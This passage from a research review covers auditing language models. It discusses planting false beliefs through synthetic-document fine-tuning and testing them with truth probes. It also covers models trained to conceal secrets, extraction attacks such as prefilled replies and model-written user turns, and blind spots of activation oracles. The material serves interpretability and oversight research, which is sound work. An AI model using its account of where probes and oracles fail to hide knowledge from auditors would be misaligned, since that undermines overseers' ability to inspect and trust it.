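Evidence reduced the model's belief in the planted claim more than argument did. In a simulated agent task, the belief fell substantially after the model ran a web search that returned a full description of the true world. The base model had learned the truth in pretraining, but when its search results described the false world, it accepted most kinds of false claim about as readily as the fine-tuned model accepted the truth. The test therefore mostly measures how far models defer to search results, so the drop is not good evidence that the planted belief was shallow.

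The researchers also tested whether SDF models were only pretending to believe the planted claims. They told the base model to pretend that a claim was true, and it did this well on direct questions. It did much worse when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning, or when a false answer could have caused real harm. In the harmful scenarios, SDF models stuck to subtle and before-cutoff claims much more often than the pretending model did.

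Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the planted beliefs. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and asked it to think critically in up to 30 steps, or for a simulated period of five seconds to a working day. They also forced it to use a fixed number of reasoning tokens. The model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace about baking cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

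However, the experiment stopped at about 1,200 reasoning tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that point. It can't show what would happen in a model that had learned to use much longer reasoning to check its own assumptions. The researchers say current training may do little to encourage this.

### The gravity model

A model sometimes passes one test of belief in a planted claim and fails another. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under the correct inverse square law, but to an eighth under the planted inverse cube law. The SDF model trained on the false law uses it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers show the model a text stating that law and ask what is wrong, it correctly identifies the law as false.

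Perhaps the model never believed the planted law and only learned to use it in physics answers. Or it may have stored both laws and use one or the other depending on how the request is worded. Pretraining included a lot of text with the inverse square law, and 40,000 documents could have added a competing answer without erasing the old one. The model might then be more likely to give the older answer when asked to find an error.

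The critique test can't easily separate these explanations, because researchers tell the model that the text contains something false. A useful control would be to give the model a text with the correct law and the same instruction. If it rejected that law too, its critique of the false law would be weak evidence of disbelief. Attribution can also affect the result, as models were in some cases better at finding a planted falsehood when researchers attributed the text to another model rather than to the model itself.

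*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that how much a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content, rather than on how the model acquired it. The gravity case fits this because the claim contradicts basic physics, and egregious claims were generally the least stable. On Dennett's view, neither "believes it" nor "disbelieves it" predicts all of this model's answers. An auditor would do better to report that the model uses the false law in calculations but rejects it when reviewing a text.

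### The standard truth probe

Behavioural tests can't rule out a model that represents a claim as false but has learned to act on it consistently. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a linear truth probe. Logistic regression turns its score, w · h + b, into a probability:

P(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation at the last token of the statement, in layer 35 of the edited Llama 70B model.

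The 200 training items came from DBpedia, a database of facts about real-world entities. Each item describes an entity, offers two categories and gives one as the answer. An item about a Colombian airline is true if the answer given is "company" and false if it is "plant". None of the items concerns a planted claim. The researchers also checked that the probe worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

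The researchers then tested the probe on 40 two-option questions about each planted claim. For example, a question about gravity offers the inverse square and inverse cube laws, and the researchers made two items from it, one with each answer. They looked for an inversion, in which the probe classifies the planted answer as true and the real answer as false.

The probe showed this inversion at a high rate in SDF models for most claims, but again not for egregious ones. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the models represented the real answers as well as the planted ones.

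But prompted models also passed the test for most claims, even though many of them gave up the claim under pressure. The standard probe therefore can't distinguish a belief stored in the weights from a claim the model is following from its prompt. Adding the warning about false training lowered the probe's reading more for prompted models than for SDF models, so the probe is more informative when combined with pressure.

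### A probe trained on the planted claims

The standard probe could score a planted claim as more true than false even if the claim still differed from genuine knowledge in some consistent way. To look for such a difference, the researchers trained what they call an adversarial probe directly on planted claims.

The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in one Llama 3.1 8B model. Together with 20 facts they had not planted, this gave 60 topics, each with true and false statements. They trained a probe at layer 15 to classify statements by whether they were actually true, so the correct label for a planted falsehood was "false". To keep the probe from memorizing the answers, they trained it on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

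The table compares the results for SDF claims.

| Class | Under pressure | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Mostly kept | Mostly reads as true | Detects none |
| Before cutoff | Mostly kept | Mostly reads as true | Detects 2 of 5 |
| Subtle | Mostly kept | Mostly reads as true | Detects them |
| Egregious | Often given up | Often reads as false | Detects them |

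The columns describe different models. The pressure tests and the standard probe used Llama 70B with one planted claim at a time, while the adversarial probe used the 8B model with 40 planted facts at once. To save computation, the researchers also left out the ordinary web text they normally mix in. These choices may explain some of the differences between the probes.

Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that went undetected as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction in the activations reliably separates the two. The experiment cannot show this, because it tested each topic with only one direction, which the probe had learned from the other 59 topics, and a different direction might have worked.

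*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a truth direction that is shared across several kinds of statement and lie but missed when probes are trained on one kind at a time. Some of those probes failed badly on other kinds, while one probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

### Does "distinguishable" mean "disbelieved"?

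A probe that can tell planted falsehoods from true claims doesn't prove that the model knows the planted claims are false, because the probe could be using any property that differs between the two groups. For example, planted claims come from synthetic text, the model learned them recently, and many were implausible to begin with.

The 20 planted true facts control for two of these properties. Slocum and colleagues used the same pipeline and training run for the true and false facts, so a probe that classified everything synthetic or recent as false would get the planted true facts wrong. The unplanted facts add another check, since the probe has to recognize ordinary truths too.

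When the researchers removed the planted true facts from the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff claims. It still mostly classified two of the five as true, compared with three before. It also mostly classified all the after-cutoff claims as true. This suggests that the activations carry some trace of synthetic training, although a change of about one claim in five is weak evidence.

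To see what the probe was using, the researchers compared a similar probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder and examined the 20 closest matches. Some of these features responded to false statements, such as conspiracy theories and geographical errors, as expected of a truth probe. Others responded to labels such as "true" and "false".

More surprisingly, features for impossible hypotheticals, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, pointed towards "false", and features for normal, traditional or cautious things pointed towards "true".

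The hypothetical features are consistent with the model storing some planted claims as part of an imagined world. The features for normality have a simpler explanation. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have learned to detect claims that the documents presented as surprising. A model that associates a claim with surprise could still believe it, just as people believe surprising truths.

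The planted true facts may not control for this, because documents about familiar truths are less likely to call them surprising. Researchers could test this explanation by counting the words that express surprise in the documents for true facts, or by removing such words from the documents for false claims and training the model again. If the probe still detected the false claims, there would be stronger evidence that the model disbelieves them.

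Subtle claims give the clearest reason not to treat detection as proof of disbelief. The adversarial probe detects them, but SDF models generally use them in new tasks and stick to them under pressure. Disbelief is a more reasonable conclusion for egregious claims, because the models also often reject them in words.

The direction a probe finds may not affect the model's answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B along several truth directions while it compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased its preference for the correct answer, while the direction that predicted truth most broadly reduced it slightly. An auditor who finds a direction that separates a planted claim from true ones should therefore test whether steering along it changes what the model says.

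### What truth probes respond to

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Slocum and colleagues used for most of their tests. Ying's group built sets of statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, in fiction, or by common ethical standards. Probes trained on one set worked well on the others. The group scores such tests by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

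A probe trained on empirical facts can tell "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" from a false statement about the same story. It could therefore rank a planted claim above the real answer even if the model had stored the claim as true only within a fictional world. To check for this, auditors could add known fictional statements to the test and see whether the planted claim resembles those more than it resembles facts.

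In another test, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so false statements were expected. Probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance, at about 0.55. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes tracked the answer a model was instructed to give rather than the truth. A similar effect might explain why prompted models pass the standard probe.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that the choice of layer also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10, it got almost every negated statement backwards, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. It had learned something closer to a mixture of truth and sentence form. By the middle of the network, the same kind of probe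 worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

Even at layer 25, a probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on harder statements that involved a count over five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was present but lay in a different direction. Many planted claims also involve more than a single simple fact, such as one about how fast the Antarctic bedrock would rise after the ice sheet collapsed. A result from layer 15 alone could miss a difference that appears in later layers.

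Probe results also depend on how the prompt is worded. For simple facts, the probe directions became almost perpendicular when Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether the statement was correct instead of just presenting it. Slocum and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training and testing their standard probe on multiple-choice items. Other auditors should also train and test probes on the same format, and repeat the test at several layers before concluding that no probe can separate planted claims from true ones.

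### The same statements in the base model

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that the tests for a planted belief are essentially the ones that researchers would use to check for a belief in a base model. An auditor with both models can therefore run every test twice. With a probe, a simple way to compare them is to calculate each model's margin in favour of the planted claim:

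m = s(planted answer) − s(real answer)

Here s is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. If the margin is −3 in the base model and +2 in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning reversed the probe's reading. If it is +1.5 in the base model and +2 in the fine-tuned model, either most of the apparent belief was there before fine-tuning, or the probe doesn't work on those statements.

Slocum and colleagues applied the standard probe to chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers. It gave moderately high belief rates for SDF models, but it also gave high rates for the base model, which had never trained on the false claims. They concluded that the probe may not transfer well to chat replies. Without the base model for comparison, the SDF models' rates could have been mistaken for evidence of planted belief.

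Fine-tuning can also change the directions that a probe relies on. Ying and colleagues compared pretrained models with their chat versions by training probes on ordinary truths and testing them on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The probes scored 0.74 in the pretrained version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe fitted to one model may therefore give wrong results on another.

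It helps to also probe statements unrelated to the planted claim. If their readings change as much as the claim's does, the probe has probably become less accurate. A separate study of truth probes in SDF models, *what happens when you train models on false facts*, found that such control beliefs stayed largely stable in Llama-3 8B compared with other categories.

On open questions about events after the cutoff, the base model declined to answer about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned models. Slocum and colleagues left these refusals out of their belief rates. Since the base model often favoured the false version when it did answer, the drop in refusals may be clearer evidence of fine-tuning than the belief rate.

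Sutradhar and Roger compared models using a J-lens, which translates middle-layer activations into words, instead of training a truth probe. They fitted the lens to the original Qwen3-8B and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and their Chinese equivalents, appeared in its output while a model processed an answer that relied on a false claim. If a model would not write such an answer itself, they gave it one written by another model.

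The original model showed far more of these words when its prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. SDF models also showed them for false claims in general, but not for the ones they had been trained on, so the lens probably had not stopped working after fine-tuning. But a model might also show no doubt because it never evaluates the claim, so a low reading is weaker evidence of belief than a high reading is of disbelief.

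The lens was most useful for Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned model after reinforcement learning, because the training had rewarded nearly the same behaviour that the behavioural test measures. The reward did not include the lens reading, which stayed low for false claims in the prompt. If auditors know that a developer has trained a model on some of these tests, they should likewise give more weight to the others.

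## Finding knowledge that a model has been trained to withhold

Most tests of belief depend on the model answering questions. But a model can learn to use a fact while refusing to state it, so asking about the fact directly gets only a refusal. In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues released three kinds of model that do this and compared techniques for extracting the withheld facts.

### Three models with secrets

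| Model | What it withholds | Examples that teach the secret | Examples that teach concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo (Gemma 2 9B) | A word, such as "gold", that it gives hints about | 300 | 150 |
| User gender (Gemma 2 9B) | Its assumption that the user is female, or in another version male | 500 | 225 |
| Side constraint (Llama 3.3 70B) | An instruction that arrives in the prompt in Base64, such as to answer in the style of a telegram | 43,092 | 5,000 |

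In the concealment examples for the Taboo model, users demand the secret word and the assistant offers a hint instead. After training, the gender model often confused questions about the user's gender with questions about its own, so 75 of its 225 examples correct this by having it reply that an AI has no gender.

The side-constraint model differs because its secret comes from the prompt. Fine-tuning only teaches the model to decode such instructions, obey them and not reveal them.

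To score a technique, the researchers had a small auditor model guess the secret from the technique's results and one exchange with the secret-keeping model. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, though a real auditor would rarely know in advance that the secret was the user's gender. For gender, the auditor chose between two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. For Taboo, it had one guess at the word. For the side constraint, it had five guesses and GPT-4 rated the closest from 0 to 100, so those figures are average ratings rather than success rates.

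### Reading a secret from the activations

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had earlier examined 20 Taboo models, each with its own secret word, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In the model whose word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37 while the model wrote hints that never included the word. Such peaks often occurred at ordinary tokens like "a" and "the".

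The researchers used this to guess the secret word automatically. They averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, discarded the tokens that the model had written, and chose the remaining token with the highest average. They had picked layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, which an auditor with no known secrets to test against could not have checked.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most, or from the tokens whose embeddings (input vectors) lie closest to the feature's direction. In the "smile" model, a feature for smiling was strongly active on many tokens in the hints.

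With one guess for each of ten replies, the logit lens and the autoencoder each found the word at least once in 35% of the models. With five guesses per reply, the logit lens reached 75% and the autoencoder 55%. Adversarial questions revealed the word in 17.5% of the models. However, another language model that only read the hints and made one guess per reply succeeded on 95% of the models, so the hints largely reveal the word's meaning even though the Taboo model withholds the word itself.

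### What helped the auditor

The October study made the secrets harder to guess and added more techniques. One compares an activation directly with the token embeddings and lists the closest tokens. For sparse-autoencoder features, the researchers favored rare ones:

score(f) = (average activation of f) × ln(1/d(f))

Here d(f) is how often the feature is active across a large body of text. Activations are multiplied by 2.3 for a feature active on one token in ten and by 9.2 for a feature active on one token in 10,000. The auditor received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to them.

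The first set of prompts was ordinary conversation. Users asked the Taboo model for a hint and asked the gender model about topics where gender rarely matters, such as posture at a desk. The bracketed numbers in the table are the auditor's scores when the reading came from the base model's activations instead.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Taboo | User gender | Side constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
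| Nothing | 42 | 52 | 24 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84 (19) | 68 (52) | 19 (13) |
| Tokens closest to the activation | 85 (30) | 56 (49) | 49 (27) |
| Tokens closest to active features | 85 (9) | 58 (42) | 35 (14) |
| Descriptions of active features | 62 (19) | 85 (50) | 20 (6) |

The gender model is the clearest case of activations revealing something that replies do not. With the replies alone, the auditor scored at chance, and automated comparison of the two models' text had also failed to detect the assumption. Feature descriptions raised the auditor's score to 85%, while feature descriptions from the base model left it at 50%.

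The base-model readings also show how easily irrelevant information misleads an auditor. On Taboo, the auditor scored 42% with the hints alone and well below that when it also had these readings. No technique was best for every kind of secret. Tokens worked well for single-word secrets, while descriptions worked better for gender, where lists of tokens sometimes contained words for both sexes. Someone who didn't know the kind of secret would not know which reading to trust.

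The second set of prompts demanded the secret directly. Here the researchers also tested black-box attacks.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Taboo | User gender | Side constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50 | 13 |
| Logit lens tokens | 4 | 66 | 21 |
| Tokens closest to the activation | 3 | 58 | 52 |
| Tokens closest to active features | 3 | 61 | 42 |
| Descriptions of active features | 1 | 87 | 26 |
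| A reply written with noise added to the activations | 1 | 57 | 17 |
| A reply sampled at high temperature | 2 | 60 | 23 |
| A reply after many examples of assistants revealing secrets | 2 | 56 | 18 |
| A reply whose opening words the auditor supplied | 4 | 95 | 96 |
| A user message that the model wrote itself | 7 | 98 | 97 |

The last two attacks nearly solved two of the settings without access to the model's activations. One supplies the opening words of the model's reply, so that disclosing the secret is the most natural way to continue. The other has the model write the user's side of the conversation, which may work because the secrecy training mostly shaped what the assistant says. Both need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives.

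The attacks did poorly on Taboo because fine-tuning had made the model very unlikely to output the English word. They worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. Noise and high temperature helped slightly, mainly because less coherent replies sometimes contained a clue, such as an emoji that suggested the user's gender.

### When there is nothing to read

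On Taboo, the auditor's success rate with the logit lens was 84% when the model was giving a hint but only 4% when it was asked directly for the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so on many runs the activations don't contain it. Giving a hint about gold requires some representation of gold. An auditor looking for a secret in the activations should therefore give the model a task that depends on the secret, even if the reply won't state it.

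The explanation fits Taboo better than the other two settings, where the best white-box scores were about the same for both kinds of prompt. In one of those settings, a question about the user's gender may be enough to activate the model's assumption about it. In the other, both kinds of prompt contain the hidden instruction.

White-box results may also depend on how the models learned their secrets. The training data contains ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn that introduces the secret. Mixing in unrelated data in a similar way weakened the traces of planted beliefs, so these secrets might have been easier to detect if the training data had included less unrelated chat.

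In their abstract, Cywiński and colleagues call white-box techniques the most effective on Taboo. These techniques did very well on requests for hints, but the researchers didn't test the black-box attacks on those requests. On direct questions, a user message written by the model itself helped the auditor most.

### Activation oracles

These methods all produce lists that someone has to interpret. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) describes a tool that answers questions about activations in plain language. An activation oracle is a copy of the model, fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter to take activations as input.

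The auditor runs the model under study on some text and records its activations at one layer. The oracle then receives a prompt with the layer's number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

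Dividing v by its length gives every input the same strength, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its size. If v is the difference between two models' activations, a negligible difference reaches the oracle at the same strength as a large one. An auditor should therefore measure the size separately.

The training data has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the words before or after the text that the activations came from.
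- 336,000 ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is negative or a statement is true.
- 64,000 ask about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone it tells the assistant to take.

The oracle is trained only on activations from the base model, not on any from fine-tuned models. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The trained oracle can then be used on any number of models fine-tuned from the same base.

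Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracles direct questions about the three secret-keeping models. On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It identified the gender in 97% of cases, about as often as the best black-box attack. On the side constraint it scored 59, a little above the best white-box method at 52 but far below the black-box attacks. On Taboo, reading only the token that opens the assistant's turn worked better than reading the whole prompt, but an auditor who didn't already know the answers would struggle to discover this.

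### Biographies and activation differences

The next test used facts that the models had not been trained to hide. The researchers invented 100 people and gave each a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They shuffled these attributes so that they could not be guessed from the names, then fine-tuned models on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. The oracle received activations only from a sentence that contained the person's name.

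The oracle answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for the open-weight models, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. Asking the fine-tuned open-weight models directly produced correct answers over 80% of the time, so an oracle is a poor substitute for direct questions when the model will answer them.

The fine-tuned models' own accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, when the researchers put the same questions in yes-or-no form. On these questions, the oracle did better than the fine-tuned model for Llama and Qwen. An auditor who asked only yes-or-no questions might have concluded that the models had learned almost nothing.

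Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle activation differences from six models that they had trained to give harmful advice, using data that was half ordinary chat. The oracle described the differences on the first ten tokens of a request for a joke, and a GPT-5 agent used the descriptions to try to work out what the training had been about. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, which means finding the rough subject, such as finance. It scored the same with the Activation Difference Lens and slightly lower without either tool. The lens needed about 100 trial runs to set its steering strength, while the oracle needed no adjustment. In later tests on other models that give harmful advice, the lens did slightly better than the oracle.

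### Did the answer come from the activations?

An oracle is a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer whatever activations it receives. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested this with problems that were either complete or missing a measurement. They took 54 short pieces of neutral text that appeared word for word in the model's reasoning in both cases. The oracle classified 53 of the 54 pieces the same way in both cases, and it never identified what was missing. It may have been reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that.

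The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues hoped to extract facts that Qwen models know but avoid discussing, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. But the oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it knows the same facts. It revealed them more readily when it received no activations, apparently because oracle training had loosened the original model's restrictions.

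Planting the secret through later fine-tuning largely avoids this problem, because an oracle made from the base model never learned it. The oracle can still guess the secret correctly. Asking it the same question with no activations, and again with the base model's activations, would show which answers it gives without the fine-tuned model's activations.

Repeated sampling helps with random errors. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time on their version of the Taboo task. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but these covered only 19.4% of the cases. But agreement doesn't protect against a consistent bias. The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested kept returning "10" and "12" on arithmetic problems with answers as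 different as −8369 and 138.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's written statement of confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training by replacing the questions about system prompts with questions about where the model's reasoning was heading, and by feeding in activations from five neighboring layers instead of one. The new oracles' answers were more specific and contained fewer invented details, although these were still common. The extra layers helped most on tasks that compare two models.

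### Blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) reported that oracles worked worse when trained on activations from the model under study. They trained 20 Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, using five secret words, and trained a separate oracle on each model's activations. The table shows how often the oracles recovered the secret word from models trained only on conversations in which the assistant gives hints.

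| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen model | 94% | 99% |
| A Taboo model with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A Taboo model with the same word | 35% | 51% |

The failure is specific to the secret word of the model the oracle was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. On models that had also learned to refuse direct requests for the word, every oracle did worse and the gaps were smaller, but training on the matching word still gave no reliable advantage.

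The information seems to reach the oracle but not its answer. A probe on the oracle's own late-layer activations identified the secret word far more often than chance, yet the logit lens often ranked the word low at the same layer. The probe might have been detecting which model the activations came from, a problem that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for some of their other probes. In a second experiment, which doesn't have this weakness, they removed the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 only. The probability of the secret word rose again, so training had changed what the oracle reports.

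In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same blind spot in the original Gemma Taboo models. They also found it in small models with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines, neither of which was secret. An oracle trained from an Italian-food model often missed that preference in other models but could still detect the submarine fixation.

They suggest a simple cause. Suppose the activation on a text x is roughly

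h(x) = m + q(x) + d(x)

where m is the model's average activation, q(x) is the part related to Italian food, and d(x) reflects what the text is about. The training questions concern only the content of the text. If q(x) is present throughout training and never helps with an answer, the oracle learns to ignore it, just as it ignores m. An oracle trained on the base model has never met q(x), so it has not learned to ignore it.

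This makes the base model important even when the auditor never subtracts its activations. An oracle trained on the fine-tuned model will probably miss what the fine-tuning added. If the base model is unavailable, the Taboo results suggest that an oracle trained on a different fine-tune of the same base model would work better. But if a behaviour emerged during pretraining, or gradually over several stages, there may be no earlier model without it.

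Fornasiere and colleagues studied an extreme case: the model behind the oracle already showed the behaviour fully. A weaker version of the behaviour might do less harm. Building the oracle on a clean base model was also not enough on its own. When they took activations from prompts unrelated to the Taboo game, no oracle recovered any of the secret words, not even the one trained on the original Gemma model.

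## Facts inferred from training examples that never state them

The Taboo models learned their secret words from hints that never contained them. Training data can also imply a fact through evidence spread over thousands of examples, none of which reveals it alone. When a model infers such a fact during training and uses it later, researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. The fact stays out of ordinary answers, even without training to conceal it, because ordinary prompts don't call for it.

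The broader idea of out-of-context reasoning dates from 2023. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Unlike the other training examples in this section, those descriptions stated the fact outright.

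### A hidden fact and two kinds of text

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, carried out the founding study. They define the task with a hidden fact z and two procedures that generate text from it:

D ~ φ_T(z), the training examples
Q ~ φ_E(z), the test questions

Every training example depends on the fact z, but none states it. The test questions take a different form, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z. The test prompt contains none of the training examples.

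In the Locations experiment, the unstated fact, z, is that "City 50337" is Paris. Each training example gives the distance or compass direction between City 50337 and a known city, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. A test question might ask which country City 50337 is in.

Searching the training data for this fact finds nothing. A search for "Paris" could return some documents, because the data covers four other codenamed cities and includes their distances to known ones. But no document connects Paris with City 50337. One distance only places the city on a circle around Sydney, and it takes several circles to fix a point. An auditor who recognized the problem could solve for the location that best fits the distances r(i) to the known cities c(i):

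ẑ = the z that minimizes Σ (distance(z, c(i)) − r(i))²

The researchers added an error of up to 200 km to each distance, but most of the error cancels out over hundreds of distances. The difficulty is suspecting that the numbers describe a place at all. Similarly, a developer who deletes every document that names a dangerous fact will find it hard to suspect that the remaining documents might still reveal it.

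### What the models inferred

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models, each on 25,225 examples about five codenamed cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the codenamed city, so a model couldn't simply name the nearest known one.

When the researchers asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. The researchers also asked which of five foods was common in that city, with the wrong options taken from neighboring countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess.

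Famous cities were easy to infer, but when the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 models answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. A model can therefore infer something different from what its training data implies, and an auditor who checks only the data could be wrong about what the model inferred.

The other four tasks hide different kinds of fact.

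| Task | Example of a hidden fact | One training example | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | "rkadzu" means x + 14 | The output of rkadzu for one number | Write a definition of rkadzu |
| Coins | The coin "KLS" lands heads 70% of the time | The result of one flip | Does KLS land heads 70 or 80 times in 100? |
| Parity | Which of eight named variables are 1 and which are 0 | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even | What is the value of this variable? |
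| Mixture of Functions | All outputs come from x − 1 or 3x | Three numbers and their outputs, with no function name | Which of these five functions could have produced the outputs? |

**Functions.** The models trained on 96,000 examples covering 19 functions, or about 5,000 per function. They could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions but had trouble with ones like 3x + 2. Results varied for no obvious reason. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of success on x + 5. Their wrong answers for x + 5 were often x + 2 or x + 3, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number. In a separate run, models could define functions as unusual as x + 883.

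**Coins.** A single flip gives little evidence of a coin's bias. In 122 flips, a coin with a 70% chance of heads lands heads about 85 times and one with an 80% chance about 98 times, with a typical spread of four or five either way. Telling the two apart with 90% reliability takes at least that many flips. Half the models trained on 70% coins and half on 80% coins. All of them preferred the answer "80", so here too the chosen answers did not show the difference. But the token probabilities showed that models trained on 80% coins preferred "80" more strongly. From the strength of this preference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

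If several variables are each 0 or 1, knowing the parity of their sum (whether it is odd or even) usually leaves many possible assignments. The parities of eight well-chosen sums would determine all eight variables, but only if solved together as simultaneous equations. GPT-3.5 models fine-tuned on such parities gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

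In the Mixture of Functions task, models had no name to attach the fact to. A model scored a point only if it picked exactly the right two functions out of five. GPT-3.5 models did this poorly, though better than their baseline.

GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They didn't train GPT-4 on Functions, because of the cost.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

A model asked to name a mystery city might say "Paris" regardless of what it had learned, so the tests need a baseline. The original GPT-3.5 is a poor one because it usually refuses to answer questions about a code it has never seen. For most tests, Treutlein and colleagues therefore kept the target answer fixed and shuffled the names. For example, if the target answer for the function rkadzu is x + 14, the baseline is how often the model gives x + 14 for the other function names. A model that always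 gave one of the 19 valid definitions but had not learned which name each belonged to would average 1 in 19, or about 5%.

The same check is useful in an audit. If the fine-tuned model answers "Paris" for City 50337 and also for codes the auditor made up, the model is giving a default answer, which isn't evidence of what it learned about City 50337.

The models most likely inferred the answers during fine-tuning, which left the results in the weights, rather than memorizing the training examples and working out the answers only when asked. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions, without allowing written reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity. On the other two tasks it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned models. If a model can't infer the city with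 the distances in its prompt, it probably can't do so by recalling them either.

With the examples in its prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5, but on Locations it still did worse than the fine-tuned models. A current model that could reason in writing or run a short program might easily find the city from the same list of distances.

### Facts that show only when combined

To answer the food question, the model must connect City 50337 to France and then France to its food. Some stored facts would appear in a model's answers only if the model combined them with other facts in this way, so it matters how well models combine what they learned in fine-tuning.

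In the Functions experiment, the models had limited success combining the functions they had learned. They beat their baseline by 6 percentage points when a prompt applied one function to the output of another, and by 20 points when it added or subtracted two functions' outputs. Addition may be easier because a model can compute both outputs at once, while applying one function to another requires computing the first output before the second. The gains were small even though the researchers had trained the models on such combinations using eight of the functions, then tested them on the rest.

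Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a stricter test of whether models can combine facts. They invented 693 sets of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained models on each fact separately. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They held back the combined questions for the other 243.

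All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They also answered most of the held-out questions correctly when they could first write out that Russ's spouse is Hay, but did no better than chance without that step.

The token probabilities did not reveal the answers either. For the two open-weight models, the researchers compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss on cities shuffled at random among the questions, and the two were nearly identical throughout training. An auditor with full access to next-token scores would therefore have found no sign of the answers to these questions, although the models had stored everything needed to work them out. The remedy is to let the model reason in writing.

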